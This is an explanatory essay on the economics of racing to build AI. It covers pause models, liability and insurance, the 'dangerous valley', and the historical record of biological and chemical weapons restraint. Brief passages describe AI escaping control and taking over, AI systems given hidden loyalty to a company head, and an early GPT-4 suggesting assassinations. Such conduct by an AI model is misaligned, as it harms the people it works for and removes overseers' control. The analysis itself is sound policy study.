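The 5% threshold comes from the growth the leader gives up by dropping to half speed, which is five percentage points a month. In return, the leader avoids all of the danger until the rival catches up, because only the most capable AI is dangerous. A pause can therefore benefit the leader without any cooperation, since the rival can't yet build anything that would cause a disaster. In Tan's model, by contrast, the rival is ready to deploy at once.

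These thresholds are high. A danger of 2% a month adds up to about 21% a year, and 5% a month to about 45%. Faster progress on safety would lower them, since keeping pace with it would then mean giving up less growth. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the thresholds would be 0.8% and 2% a month.

The race may also have gone on too long for a shared danger to stop it, even a danger that would have kept the two companies from starting. AI that is already ahead of safety stays dangerous during a pause, and if it is very far ahead, safety needs a long time to catch up. The leader then does better by continuing to race, even when the danger is above the upper threshold.

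Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a leading country can also make everyone safer by pausing alone. In his example, the follower is six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A full-speed race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and keeps working on safety, the chance falls to 29%. If both countries pause for that long, it is only slightly lower, at 27%.

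But the leader would lose its lead if it paused for longer. If both countries paused together, they could do so for 24 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 7%. These figures also assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI defensively. If the follower's project instead stays dangerous until it is complete, the chance of catastrophe is 99% if both countries race, and a pause by the leader lowers it only to 94%.

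Slowing down at the wrong time can make things worse. Gan considers a ceiling on the monthly risk from the leader's AI. If there were no foreign rival, the ceiling would cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by that AI from 75% to 65%. With a rival racing, it raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable, and gives the less careful follower time to catch up.

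In Gan's model of companies, a pause also helps only because safety research makes later systems less dangerous. Without that research, slowing down would just lengthen the time people are exposed to dangerous AI, and even a rule binding every company would not slow the race.

### How rivals respond

When the danger is between Fudenberg and Koh's two thresholds, a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do later. In one of their examples, a company with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

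Each company can hold the other to the safer outcome by keeping pace with safety as long as the other does, and threatening to race forever if the other breaks away. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger is no higher than the upper threshold, this threat works if and only if both companies would rather keep pace with safety together than race together. The shared danger slows the race in this case because racing would bring the danger back.

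But a company can't respond to progress it doesn't know about, and AI companies often have stronger models than the ones they have released. While its progress stays hidden, a company can build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. In the example with thresholds of 2% and 5%, suppose the companies discount future profits by 5% a month. If the danger is 3% a month, restraint can hold even if rivals learn of new progress almost 12 months late. At 2.2%, it fails once the delay is longer than about two months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside the companies and report on their progress, which would shorten the delay.

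Rivals respond much less in Gan's model of three companies. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. During that period, each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each counts only its own part of the shared loss, so s is one third.

| What the companies do | Share of computing power spent on capability | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
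|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 69 months for one, about 20 for the others | 57% |
| All three follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One company's extreme restraint therefore achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. Its rivals might even speed up in response to a smaller cut, if the prize for winning were smaller than Gan assumes.

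Part of the difference from Fudenberg and Koh arises because Gan's companies each choose one share and stick to it, so none of them can offer to slow down for as long as the others do, or threaten to speed up if they don't. Real companies can do both, though perhaps not reliably. The model shows that a company should expect little from setting a good example, but it doesn't cover what the company could achieve by bargaining.

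The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability, and sets the strength of competition so that they would choose to do so. The model calculates the common rule's 69 months and 6% from these inputs. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule would lower it to about 4%.

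In a paper on countries, Gan examines how long an agreement to pause could last. Both sides keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret project goes faster the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen AI if it started when the pause began, but under six months if it started two years later. As the pause goes on, the leader has less time to notice and respond, so both countries need more monitoring.

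In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. Inspectors need only about a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, because cheating is then worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Even so, the monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving its cost would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. The payoffs are invented, so these durations are only illustrations.

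A very large danger can also weaken an agreement. With the 80% chance of catastrophe from Gan's racing scenario, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather let the rival go ahead than start racing again and add to the danger. The rival would then have no reason to fear getting caught. After about six months of safety research, racing would be less deadly, and the leader's threat to race again would become believable. In Tan's model, by contrast, no danger is large enough to make a developer let its rival go first.

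### What coming second is worth

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because the winner's AGI would dominate it economically and militarily. That may describe how some governments see the race between the United States and China, but it fits companies less well, since the second-best AI company can still have many customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that falls behind keeps earning profits and can catch up. Gan gives a company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals only a 55% chance of winning the main commercial prize.

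Tan's two remedies are meant to make winning less attractive. One is to share the prize, perhaps through a windfall clause, a promise to hand over part of any enormous profits from AGI. In the example with a loss of 100, counting both sides' losses, a developer should deploy only if the AGI is worth more than 51.25. The follower would have to be promised about 49% to delay deployment until then. A promise of 25% would only raise the value at which the developer deploys from 1.25 to 2.5.

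His other remedy is private liability. A developer would put down a deposit before deploying and lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. It would have to pay in advance because there might be nobody left to collect after a global catastrophe. The follower wouldn't pay, so this cost doesn't cancel out. Reaching the same threshold of 51.25 would take a deposit of 200, twice the loss from the catastrophe. Tan admits that no company or government could afford that much, but argues that smaller deposits would still help.

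By Tan's formula, a deposit of 10 would raise the threshold to 3.75, which isn't enough to stop a developer from deploying an AGI worth 10. But the formula assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if its AGI is misaligned. If it lost the deposit for any uncertified deployment, as Tan's description of the scheme implies, the threshold would be 13.75, and the developer would wait. So even a modest deposit could matter if somebody could collect it. A national regulator could probably make a company pay, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China pay.

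Competition for the prize also explains much of the racing in Gan's model. If the companies' speed had no effect on who won, they would take 55 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. Each would still ignore the harm to the other two, yet they would slow down almost as much as under a common rule. However, this result is partly due to the high danger Gan assumes. When racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, competition matters less, and the companies' neglect of each other's losses explains slightly more of the extra risk on average.

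Publishing all research immediately would solve both problems in the model. No company could get ahead, and each company's work would push every company towards the same danger, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies release open-source work late and leave out some research. Their releases can also help foreign rivals, which this model doesn't include.

How much a state loses by coming second depends on how hostile it and its rival are to each other. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state's loss is 1 in a shared disaster and e if it loses the race, where e is between zero and one and measures the enmity between the two states. For example, e would be small for the United States and Britain, because the United States would hardly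 mind if Britain developed a weapon first. In the model, higher enmity often raises the risk of disaster and never lowers it.

The effect of a state's position is less obvious. Suppose a state that is behind will certainly lose if it waits. If it uses its crude version now, it has a 30% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a 59% chance of losing. If a disaster counts as a harm of 1 and losing as a harm of e, the state's expected harm is 0.11 + 0.59e if it gambles and e if it waits. It should gamble if e is above about 0.27. If its chance of winning is only 3% and the chance of disaster is still 11%, e has to be above about 0.79.

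This simplified version of Stafford and colleagues' model shows why they worry most about a hostile state that is behind but still has a decent chance of winning. If that state catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so a close race may be safer than an unequal one. When enmity is moderate or the state is hopelessly far behind, it doesn't gamble, and closing the gap makes the race more dangerous. Gan's model gives a separate reason to worry about close races. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little warning to support an agreement at his assumed cost of monitoring.

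If an accident would harm only the state that caused it, a state has no reason to rush to prevent its rival from having one. Stafford and colleagues find that it may still take dangerous shortcuts because it fears losing the race.

Making the technology safer doesn't always help. In one of their examples with fairly low enmity, neither state uses its most powerful version if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but both always use it if that chance is below about 17%. A safety improvement from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall risk. The effect is weaker in Gan's model. When every company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies also race faster, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule, the same share would bring the chance down to about 4%. For the same reason,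 Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to reduce the danger without slowing the race.

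## How much of the harm do the deciders bear?

The people in charge of a company or a state make its decisions. Founders and executives use shareholders' money and choose how fast an AI company moves, and political leaders choose on behalf of citizens. These people can gain and lose very different amounts from the same AI, so a danger that would make some of them stop may not worry others much.

In an invented example, a founder's whole fortune is in one AI company, while a pension fund has 2% of its money there and the rest spread across other businesses. A risky launch will either double the company's value or cause a disaster that bankrupts it and takes 10% off the value of everything else. The fund gains 2% if the launch works and loses 11.8% if it doesn't (its 2% stake plus a tenth of the other 98%). It should therefore oppose the launch if the chance of disaster is above about 14%.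 The founder will either double the fortune or lose it, and so gains on average if that chance is below 50%. The fund is more cautious because it owns part of the businesses that the disaster would damage, but the founder usually has much more say over the launch.

### A company can lose only what it owns

Under limited liability, shareholders of a company that causes a disaster can lose the money they put in, but courts can't normally take their houses to pay the victims. The company itself can pay no more than it owns, and lawyers call anyone who can't pay in full "judgment proof".

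In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm as if it did $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on making it safe.

Suppose an AI company can pay $1 billion for a safety measure that cuts the chance of a $1,000 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The measure prevents $10 billion of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But a company worth $50 billion won't buy it, because it saves itself only 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. The company would have to be worth more than $100 billion to save more than it spends. Making the disaster ten times as bad wouldn't change this, because the company would still lose only what it has.

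That example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell found that the problem is less severe if a company pays only when it was careless, because proper care then removes the liability instead of just making it less likely. If courts counted the $1 billion measure as proper care, buying it would save the company 2% of its value instead of 1%, and any company worth more than $50 billion would buy it. But courts would first have to work out what proper care means for a technology that its own developers don't fully understand.

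Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests how little may be left for people with claims against an AI company. Several families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots, which play celebrities and fictional characters, had encouraged their children to harm or kill themselves. It was once worth $1 billion but had $50 million to $100 million in assets when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). In December it accepted bids totaling a little over $52 million, according to its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company had proposed in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, which usually means that buyers don't take on the seller's debts to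 people it harmed.

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, both founders had already gone back to Google, and Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in 2025, had moved to Disney. The lawsuits did have some effect, as the company settled five of them and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots, though only after the deaths. But the lawsuits may not have been the main cause of the bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the new chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Character.AI was also competing with much larger companies.

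### What liability and insurance would change

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines which AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay but that many start-ups would go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. His figures are from mid-2025, and investors now value Anthropic at many times the $60 billion it was worth then.

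Even the richest companies might be unable to pay for a much larger disaster, and insurers couldn't help much. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to spare for unexpected losses, so a $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

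In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that governments should make the leading developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. Trout took the idea from nuclear power. A developer would be liable for a catastrophe even if it had been careful, nobody else would be liable, and the developer's liability would be capped.

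A developer has to pay an insurance premium even if no disaster happens. If the premium rises with the danger, it works like the private cost in the RAND game, since a developer can avoid it by holding back even when its rival is building. But the premium would be small compared with the expected harm. If the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1% a year, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, while a fair premium for $20 billion of cover is $200 million a year.

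Trout hopes for more from the insurer's power to inspect developers and refuse to cover careless ones, but this works only if the insurer can tell who is careless. Shavell warned that insurance could make a nuclear operator less careful if the insurer couldn't judge how well the operator trained its staff. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found the same weakness in compulsory insurance. Judging how well a company has trained an AI model is probably harder still. Tan's proposed deposit has a different advantage, because nobody has to collect the money from a bankrupt company.

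Trout was surprised to find that a shortage of assets probably isn't the main reason AI companies take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more blame on competition. A company will win customers if it stops its chatbot from making things up, but it may gain nothing by preventing a rare catastrophe. If so, making companies pay for more of the harm will help less than one might expect, because they think they can gain so much by going faster.

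The law could also make companies pay for less of the harm. In April 2026 OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and at least $1 billion of property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (PPC Land, 2026). A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore owe nothing for a disaster that killed 100 people, though it could still be sued over smaller harms.

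Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety plans and make them liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe distress.

### The dangerous valley

When a developer bears only a small part of the harm, making its AI safer can leave everyone else worse off. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the "dangerous valley" problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. A selfish developer won't deploy AI that is likely to ruin it. It will deploy very reliable AI, which is fine for everyone. The problem arises between these two cases, when AI is safe enough for the developer to profit from but not safe enough for the public.

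Suppose deployment brings the developer a gain of 1 unit, and a disaster would cause 100 units of harm, of which the developer would bear 10%. If p is the chance of disaster, deployment is worth 1 − 10p to the developer and 1 − 100p to society as a whole. The developer deploys if the risk is below 10%, but deployment benefits society only if the risk is below 1%.

| Chance of disaster | Value to the developer | Value to society | Does the developer deploy? |
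|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1 | −19 | No |
| 9% | 0.1 | −8 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.5 | −4 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.5 | Yes |

At a 20% risk, the developer doesn't deploy the AI, so nobody is harmed. If safety research lowers the risk to 9%, the developer deploys it and society can expect to lose 8. Each further reduction in risk helps society, which can expect a net gain once the risk is below 1%. Guest and colleagues consider alignment research extremely valuable and don't want anyone to stop it. The valley, where partial progress leaves society worse off, is mainly a reason not to stop the research halfway.

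Limited liability widens the range of risks that a developer would accept but society would not. If the disaster did 1,000 units of harm and the developer still had only 10 to lose, the developer would deploy at any risk below 10%, but society would want the risk below 0.1%.

However, the example assumes that only the developer gains. If the AI also brought other people benefits worth 9, perhaps as new medicines, society's total gain would be 10. Society would then accept a risk of up to 10%, just like the developer, and there would be no valley. The valley exists only when the developer's share of the harm is smaller than its share of the gain, so people who expect AI's benefits to spread widely have less reason to worry about the valley.

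In Stafford and colleagues' model, a safety improvement could also increase the overall risk, but only because two states were racing. A developer with no rivals can end up in the dangerous valley, and can do so by accident if it overestimates how safe its AI is. Because a powerful system may be dangerous before anyone deploys it, the same problem can affect the decision to start or continue training.

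Guest and colleagues suggest that developers should need a licence from a regulator, whose interests would probably be closer to the public's. They also suggest a windfall clause, this time with the profits going to the public. In the example, a developer that had to give away half of its gain would deploy only if the risk was below 5%. It would have to give away 90% to bring its limit down to society's 1%.

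### When the AI obeys its owner

Perfect alignment would get a developer safely across the valley, but it wouldn't protect anyone from the developer. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal" problem, where the principal is the person or organisation whose wishes the AI follows. Better alignment makes a chatbot more likely to refuse to help customers make biological weapons if the company doesn't want it to help them. But it also makes an AI more effective at causing harm when the company or government that controls it wants to do harm.

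An early version of GPT-4 showed how an AI might obey the wrong person. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester pretended to be a radical opponent of AI, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and gave their names.

Alignment also makes the AI safer for its owner. A dictator might hesitate to replace his guards with robots that could turn on him. If engineers made the robots completely obedient, he would lose his selfish reason to hesitate. The harm from the robots would then fall only on others, and his opponents would be in more danger than before.

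Guest and colleagues recommend keeping powerful AI away from malicious people by denying them licences, controlling access to large computing clusters, and limiting the release of model files that anyone could retrain. Governments would have to do most of this, so it would not help much against a malicious government.

### Leaders and citizens

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over a country, including an established democracy. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle.

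A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief as well as the law. If nobody settled which should come first, the robots might follow an illegal order. The head of an AI company could secretly replace the staff with AI systems and tell those systems to make the next generation loyal to the chief executive. Each generation could pass this loyalty on, eventually to systems that control weapons. A small group with sole access to the best AI could also use it to design new weapons or hack existing ones. The group might not need many weapons, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the rest of the army did not intervene.

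Katzke and Futerman also worry that a successful national AI project would concentrate power at home. That danger to the country's citizens may be an opportunity for the person who decides whether to build the AI, so it may not deter that person.

Making an AI safer can leave citizens worse off if it leads their leader to build it. Suppose the AI might escape control and kill everyone, a loss of 10 for the leader and for each citizen. If it works, the leader gains lasting power worth 3, and each citizen loses freedoms worth 2. At a 30% chance of failure, the leader expects 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10, or −0.9, and doesn't build it, so the citizens lose nothing. If researchers cut the chance to 10%, the leader expects 1.7 and builds it, while each citizen expects to lose 2.8. Even if the chance falls to zero, the leader gains 3 and each citizen loses 2.

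This argument is about AI much more capable than any that existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025, and some of it depends on armies handing over a great deal of control to AI. Forethought expects scrutiny of military AI to make that harder. But a leader could use AI to gain a lot of power without a coup, for instance through surveillance and censorship.

Some leaders would also be in danger themselves. A president has a selfish reason to check that military AI isn't secretly loyal to the head of the company that made it, and the head of the company has reason to worry about the president. Forethought hopes to use these fears while nobody knows who would win. It wants AI developers to test their models for secret loyalties, and governments to buy military AI from several companies so that no one person controls enough of it to seize power. These are selfish reasons to share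 control of AI, but not necessarily to build it more slowly. A coup leader might also fail to notice that the AI was misaligned, and the coup could then succeed for a while before the AI took over.

Leaders may also be in more of a hurry than the public. The presidents of the United States and China are 80 and 73, and safe superintelligence might cure the diseases most likely to kill them. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%, and anyone still alive when safe superintelligence arrived could live for a very long time. A leader with a 4% annual risk of death has a 66% chance of surviving the wait, so their chance of reaching that future is about 60% (0.66 × 0.9). Rushing raises it to 80%. A young citizen with a 0.1% annual risk of death has an 89% chance by waiting and an 80% chance by rushing.

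Two people can agree completely about the danger and still want different things because of their ages. If both care only about their own survival, an old leader should rush and a young citizen should want to wait. Many old people do care about their grandchildren, though, and most founders of AI companies are much younger than these presidents.

### Would fear of death close the gap?

If AI caused human extinction, founders and presidents would die too, along with their families. Neither bankruptcy nor insurance would help them. The people in charge of AI therefore do have something to lose. If everyone also had the same amount to gain, the deciders' incentives would match everyone else's.

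Even if a founder and an ordinary person would lose the same amount by dying, the founder may accept more risk. Suppose the founder gains 1 from deploying an AI system, the ordinary person gains 0.1, and each would lose 10 by dying. The founder should accept up to a 10% chance of extinction and the ordinary person only up to 1%. These are the same limits as in the dangerous valley, even though everyone now has the same amount to lose. Fear of death would stop this founder from deploying at a 20% risk, but not at 5%.

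A founder's fear of dying would do even less to prevent disasters that most people survive. If a founder's AI had a 10% chance of causing a pandemic that killed 2% of humanity, the founder's own chance of dying in it would be about 0.2%, or lower with enough money and warning. The expected death toll would be about 16 million.

Founders can also be wrong about the danger. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 12%, and five founders put it at 6%, 9%, 12%, 15% and 18%. Their estimates are right on average, and each founder would refuse to deploy if they thought the chance was above 10%. The two with the lowest estimates would deploy, and the caution of the other three would not protect anyone. Trout thinks overconfidence is common among founders in young industries like AI.

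A founder may also believe that stopping wouldn't help. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10 to 25% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Amodei has kept building AI since then. That isn't necessarily reckless, because he may think the danger would be greater if Anthropic left the work to others. Fear of dying in a catastrophe won't make someone stop if they think stopping would make one more likely.

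## Did states give up weapons because they endangered themselves?

If danger to its owner were enough to stop a technology, states should already have given up some weapons for that reason. Germs can spread back to the country that releases them, and gas can blow back onto the troops who use it. A supporting example would be a state that gave up a weapon it could have kept, without waiting for its rivals, mainly because it feared the weapon would harm its own side. The most promising case is the American decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969, and many of the documents behind it are now public.

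### Why Nixon renounced biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant to sicken people without killing them, and would do only defensive research. He did not wait for the Soviet Union, and only Canada had backed a treaty proposed by Britain. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) justified the decision by the "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" of germ warfare, which he thought might include global epidemics. An epidemic would be a shared harm because it could reach Americans even if it began with American weapons.

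Officials gave this fear less weight in private. In October 1969, staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, summarised the options. They called biological agents "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be confident of confining the effects even to a large target area, but they treated this mainly as a reason the weapons were useless. They also considered the agents unreliable, and probably redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Retaliating with them would be slow, because the United States would have to notice an attack, deliver its own germs and then wait for people to fall ill. The staff warned that a secret germ attack by someone else could kill a large part of the American population, but American disarmament would not prevent such an attack.

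Officials met on 30 October to discuss chemical and biological weapons. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), record that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked why the United States would need germs if it was also using nuclear weapons. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that it would depend on how much destruction was wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether they could be sure an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy answered that the population could be prepared, then moved on to another argument. The minutes do not record anyone asking whether an epidemic might reach the United States.

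The United States also lost little by giving up the weapons. Vannoy told the meeting that the country had no militarily significant quantities of lethal agents, and that its plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, was spending about $5 million a year. A State Department official estimated that the government could go from research to production in two to three years if it changed its mind. G was therefore small in the rule for when holding back is worthwhile.

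G may even have been negative, because keeping the weapons was politically damaging. Nixon could therefore gain by giving them up, even if he wasn't afraid of them. The Vietnam War had made chemical and biological warfare unpopular, and Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review partly because he expected more criticism. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes how Nixon sought as much good publicity as possible from the result. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, couldn't have managed it.

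William Safire, who drafted the renunciation, remembered Nixon giving him a blunter reason than the public one. In Safire's *Iraqi Germs Cannot Be Ignored*, Nixon tells him that the United States would never use germs, so they are no good as a deterrent, and adds, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Safire published this long afterwards, so the wording may be unreliable, but the reasoning matches what the council's staff wrote in October 1969.

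Nixon's decisions about other weapons help to show whether he gave up biological weapons because he feared an epidemic or because they had little military value. He kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if they did, according to the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*. This fits both explanations, since nerve gas can't start an epidemic and works quickly enough to be useful in battle. In February 1970, he also renounced toxins, which are poisons made by living things, such as botulinum toxin. Toxins can't multiply or pass from one person to another, so fear of an epidemic can't explain that decision. Low military value can explain it, because the Joint Chiefs thought only one of the toxins in the stockpile, an incapacitant, was worth any more research. Nixon may also have wanted to avoid an exception that would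 make his first announcement look insincere.

American officials may also have given up biological weapons because they feared other countries would acquire them. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that such weapons weren't worth having, although secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised Kissinger, argued that the United States could have an important and possibly decisive effect on whether others took up these weapons. Fear of other countries' weapons would be a selfish reason for restraint, but restraint reduces that danger only if other countries follow the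 American example.

Unilateral restraint is possible, since the United States disarmed without a promise from the Soviet Union, its main rival, and without a way to verify what the Soviets were doing. Officials admitted that they could not detect Soviet production without inspecting the sites. Fear of an uncontrollable epidemic probably made the decision easier, but the other reasons seem sufficient on their own.

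### The Soviet Union did the opposite

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. If danger to the owner produced restraint, Soviet leaders should have been more cautious than Nixon, because their programme had already killed Soviet citizens.

In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of the Soviet army's main germ-weapons institute, infected himself with plague during a vaccine experiment. Before he had symptoms, he travelled to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people. All three died. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that Kremlin officials decided the institute had endangered the capital, so they moved it to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away. In the early 1970s, smallpox virus escaped from an outdoor weapons test on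 an island in the Aral Sea. It infected a scientist on a passing research ship, who carried it back to port, where several people died. Smallpox spreads easily between people, so it is the kind of weapon Nixon's public argument was about.

Soviet officers shared some of the American doubts about whether germs were useful as weapons. Most senior defence officials of the late 1960s thought nuclear weapons far superior, and one scientist who later worked in the germ weapons programme claimed that the military had considered closing it. According to Zilinskas, two men persuaded them otherwise. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a brilliant biochemist who also had a career in the Communist Party, and Yefim Smirnov was a general who had promoted germ weapons for decades. They argued that genetic engineering could produce much better weapons than nature had. Soviet biologists had their own reason to support the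 work. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin, had suppressed genetics for a generation, and military money was a way to catch up with the West.

The weapons were no less dangerous to the Soviet Union, but its leaders now expected to gain more from them. In 1973 they created Biopreparat, an organisation with some 40 research and production sites. It looked like a civilian biotechnology business, but the defence ministry paid for it, according to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999).

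In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over homes and nearby villages. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reports 68 deaths. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, heard that one shift had removed a clogged air filter and left a note asking the next shift to replace it, but nobody noticed it was missing for several hours. Dawn, which retells his account, adds that the military told neither the civilian authorities nor the public what had happened. Local health officials had to work out for themselves what to do.

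The leaders reacted much as they had in 1937. They closed the production plant in Sverdlovsk and moved its work to Stepnogorsk, on the empty steppe of Kazakhstan. Construction there began in 1982, and specialists and equipment from Sverdlovsk arrived between 1984 and 1987. Bozheyeva and colleagues report that by 1988 the team there had developed the Soviet Union's deadliest anthrax. According to NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*, Western experts estimated that the facility could make 300 metric tons of it in ten months, though it never went into full production.

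The deaths in Sverdlovsk were private harm for the Soviet state, the kind that should be most likely to produce restraint. But the state could reduce the harm from the next leak by putting the plant somewhere with fewer people, which was much easier than giving up the weapon. And like a founder who is safe from the accidents their company causes, the people who made the decision didn't live downwind.

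Secrecy also protected them from the public criticism that Nixon faced. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman 2010) describes Kremlin documents from the last years of the Cold War. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that there had been no accident at the military compound, and the foreign ministry backed down. In May the official in charge of the arms industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a very selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes from it that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to the world. Any dangers they hid from Gorbachev could not give him a reason to restrain the programme.

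Nixon's example did not reassure the Soviets either. Their officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), which reports on a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Soviet suspicions weren't absurd, since a Senate investigation revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. They can't have started the expansion, though, because Zilinskas dates that decision to between 1969 and 1971.

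Nobody outside Russia can be sure how Soviet leaders weighed the danger, because the documents behind the decision are still secret. Most of what is known comes from scientists in the civilian part of the programme, who were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. But the programme continued despite a treaty and several fatal accidents, and Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered it closed only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Even then, the Russian military hid what was left of it from civilian leaders, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

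### Gas that blew back at Loos

An army that releases gas from cylinders depends on the wind. On 25 September 1915, at Loos in northern France, the British army used poison gas for the first time, five months after Germany's first large chlorine attack at Ypres. That morning Douglas Haig, the general in command of the attack, had an aide light a cigarette to see which way the smoke went. There was barely any wind, but Haig went ahead. Along parts of the front the chlorine hung in front of the British trenches or drifted back into them. More than 2,000 British soldiers became gas casualties, though only a handful died.

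This harm came from the British army's own gas and did not affect the Germans, but it was small compared with the tens of thousands of casualties from German guns in the same battle. In his official dispatch the following month, Sir John French, the British commander-in-chief, called the British gas attack a "marked success" and wrote that German gas attacks had compelled him to use similar methods. Germany was already using gas, so if Britain had stopped, its soldiers would still have been exposed to gas but unable to retaliate with it.

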